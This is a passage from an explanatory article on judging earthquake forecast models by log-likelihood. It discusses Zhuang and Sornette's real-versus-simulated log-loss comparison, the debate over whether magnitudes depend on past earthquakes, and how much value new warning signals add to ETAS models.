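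Zhuang and Sornette also propose comparing a model's log loss on real data with its log loss on data simulated from the model, which is the entropy of its forecasts. If the model does better on the real data, they conclude that reality has structure that the model lacks. The forecaster who puts the chance of heads at 0.4 would expect a log loss of 0.673 nats but gets 0.612. According to the paper, ETAS models may do better on real records than on their own simulations because real earthquakes are confined to faults.

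A difference larger than the sampling error proves that the model is wrong, but a model can also be wrong without such a difference, as the example of forecaster B showed. The size of the difference doesn't measure the remaining gap either. For the forecaster who says 0.4, the difference is 0.061 nats and the gap is 0.050 nats.

Researchers still disagree about whether past earthquakes help to predict the magnitude of the next one. Some models that allow for this have achieved higher likelihoods than standard ETAS when tested on past records in chronological order. But seismic networks miss many small earthquakes just after a large one. The recorded magnitudes then depend on recent events even if the true magnitudes don't, and a model can gain log-likelihood by predicting what the network will miss. Several studies that corrected cautiously for this found no significant dependence, while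 a 2026 neural-network analysis concluded that magnitudes do depend on past earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether one of the studies supporting dependence was cautious enough.

The same problem arises with other possible warning signs, such as ground deformation. A signal recorded during or after an earthquake can carry a lot of information about it but be useless for forecasting. Zhuang and Sornette therefore count only information available before the event, and measure a new signal's value by the average gain in log-likelihood from adding it to a model that already uses the earthquake record. Researchers have tested earthquake models in a similar way in organised experiments since the 2000s. Variants of ETAS with a background rate that differs from place to place have almost always performed best, and no other type of warning sign has yet shown a consistent benefit.
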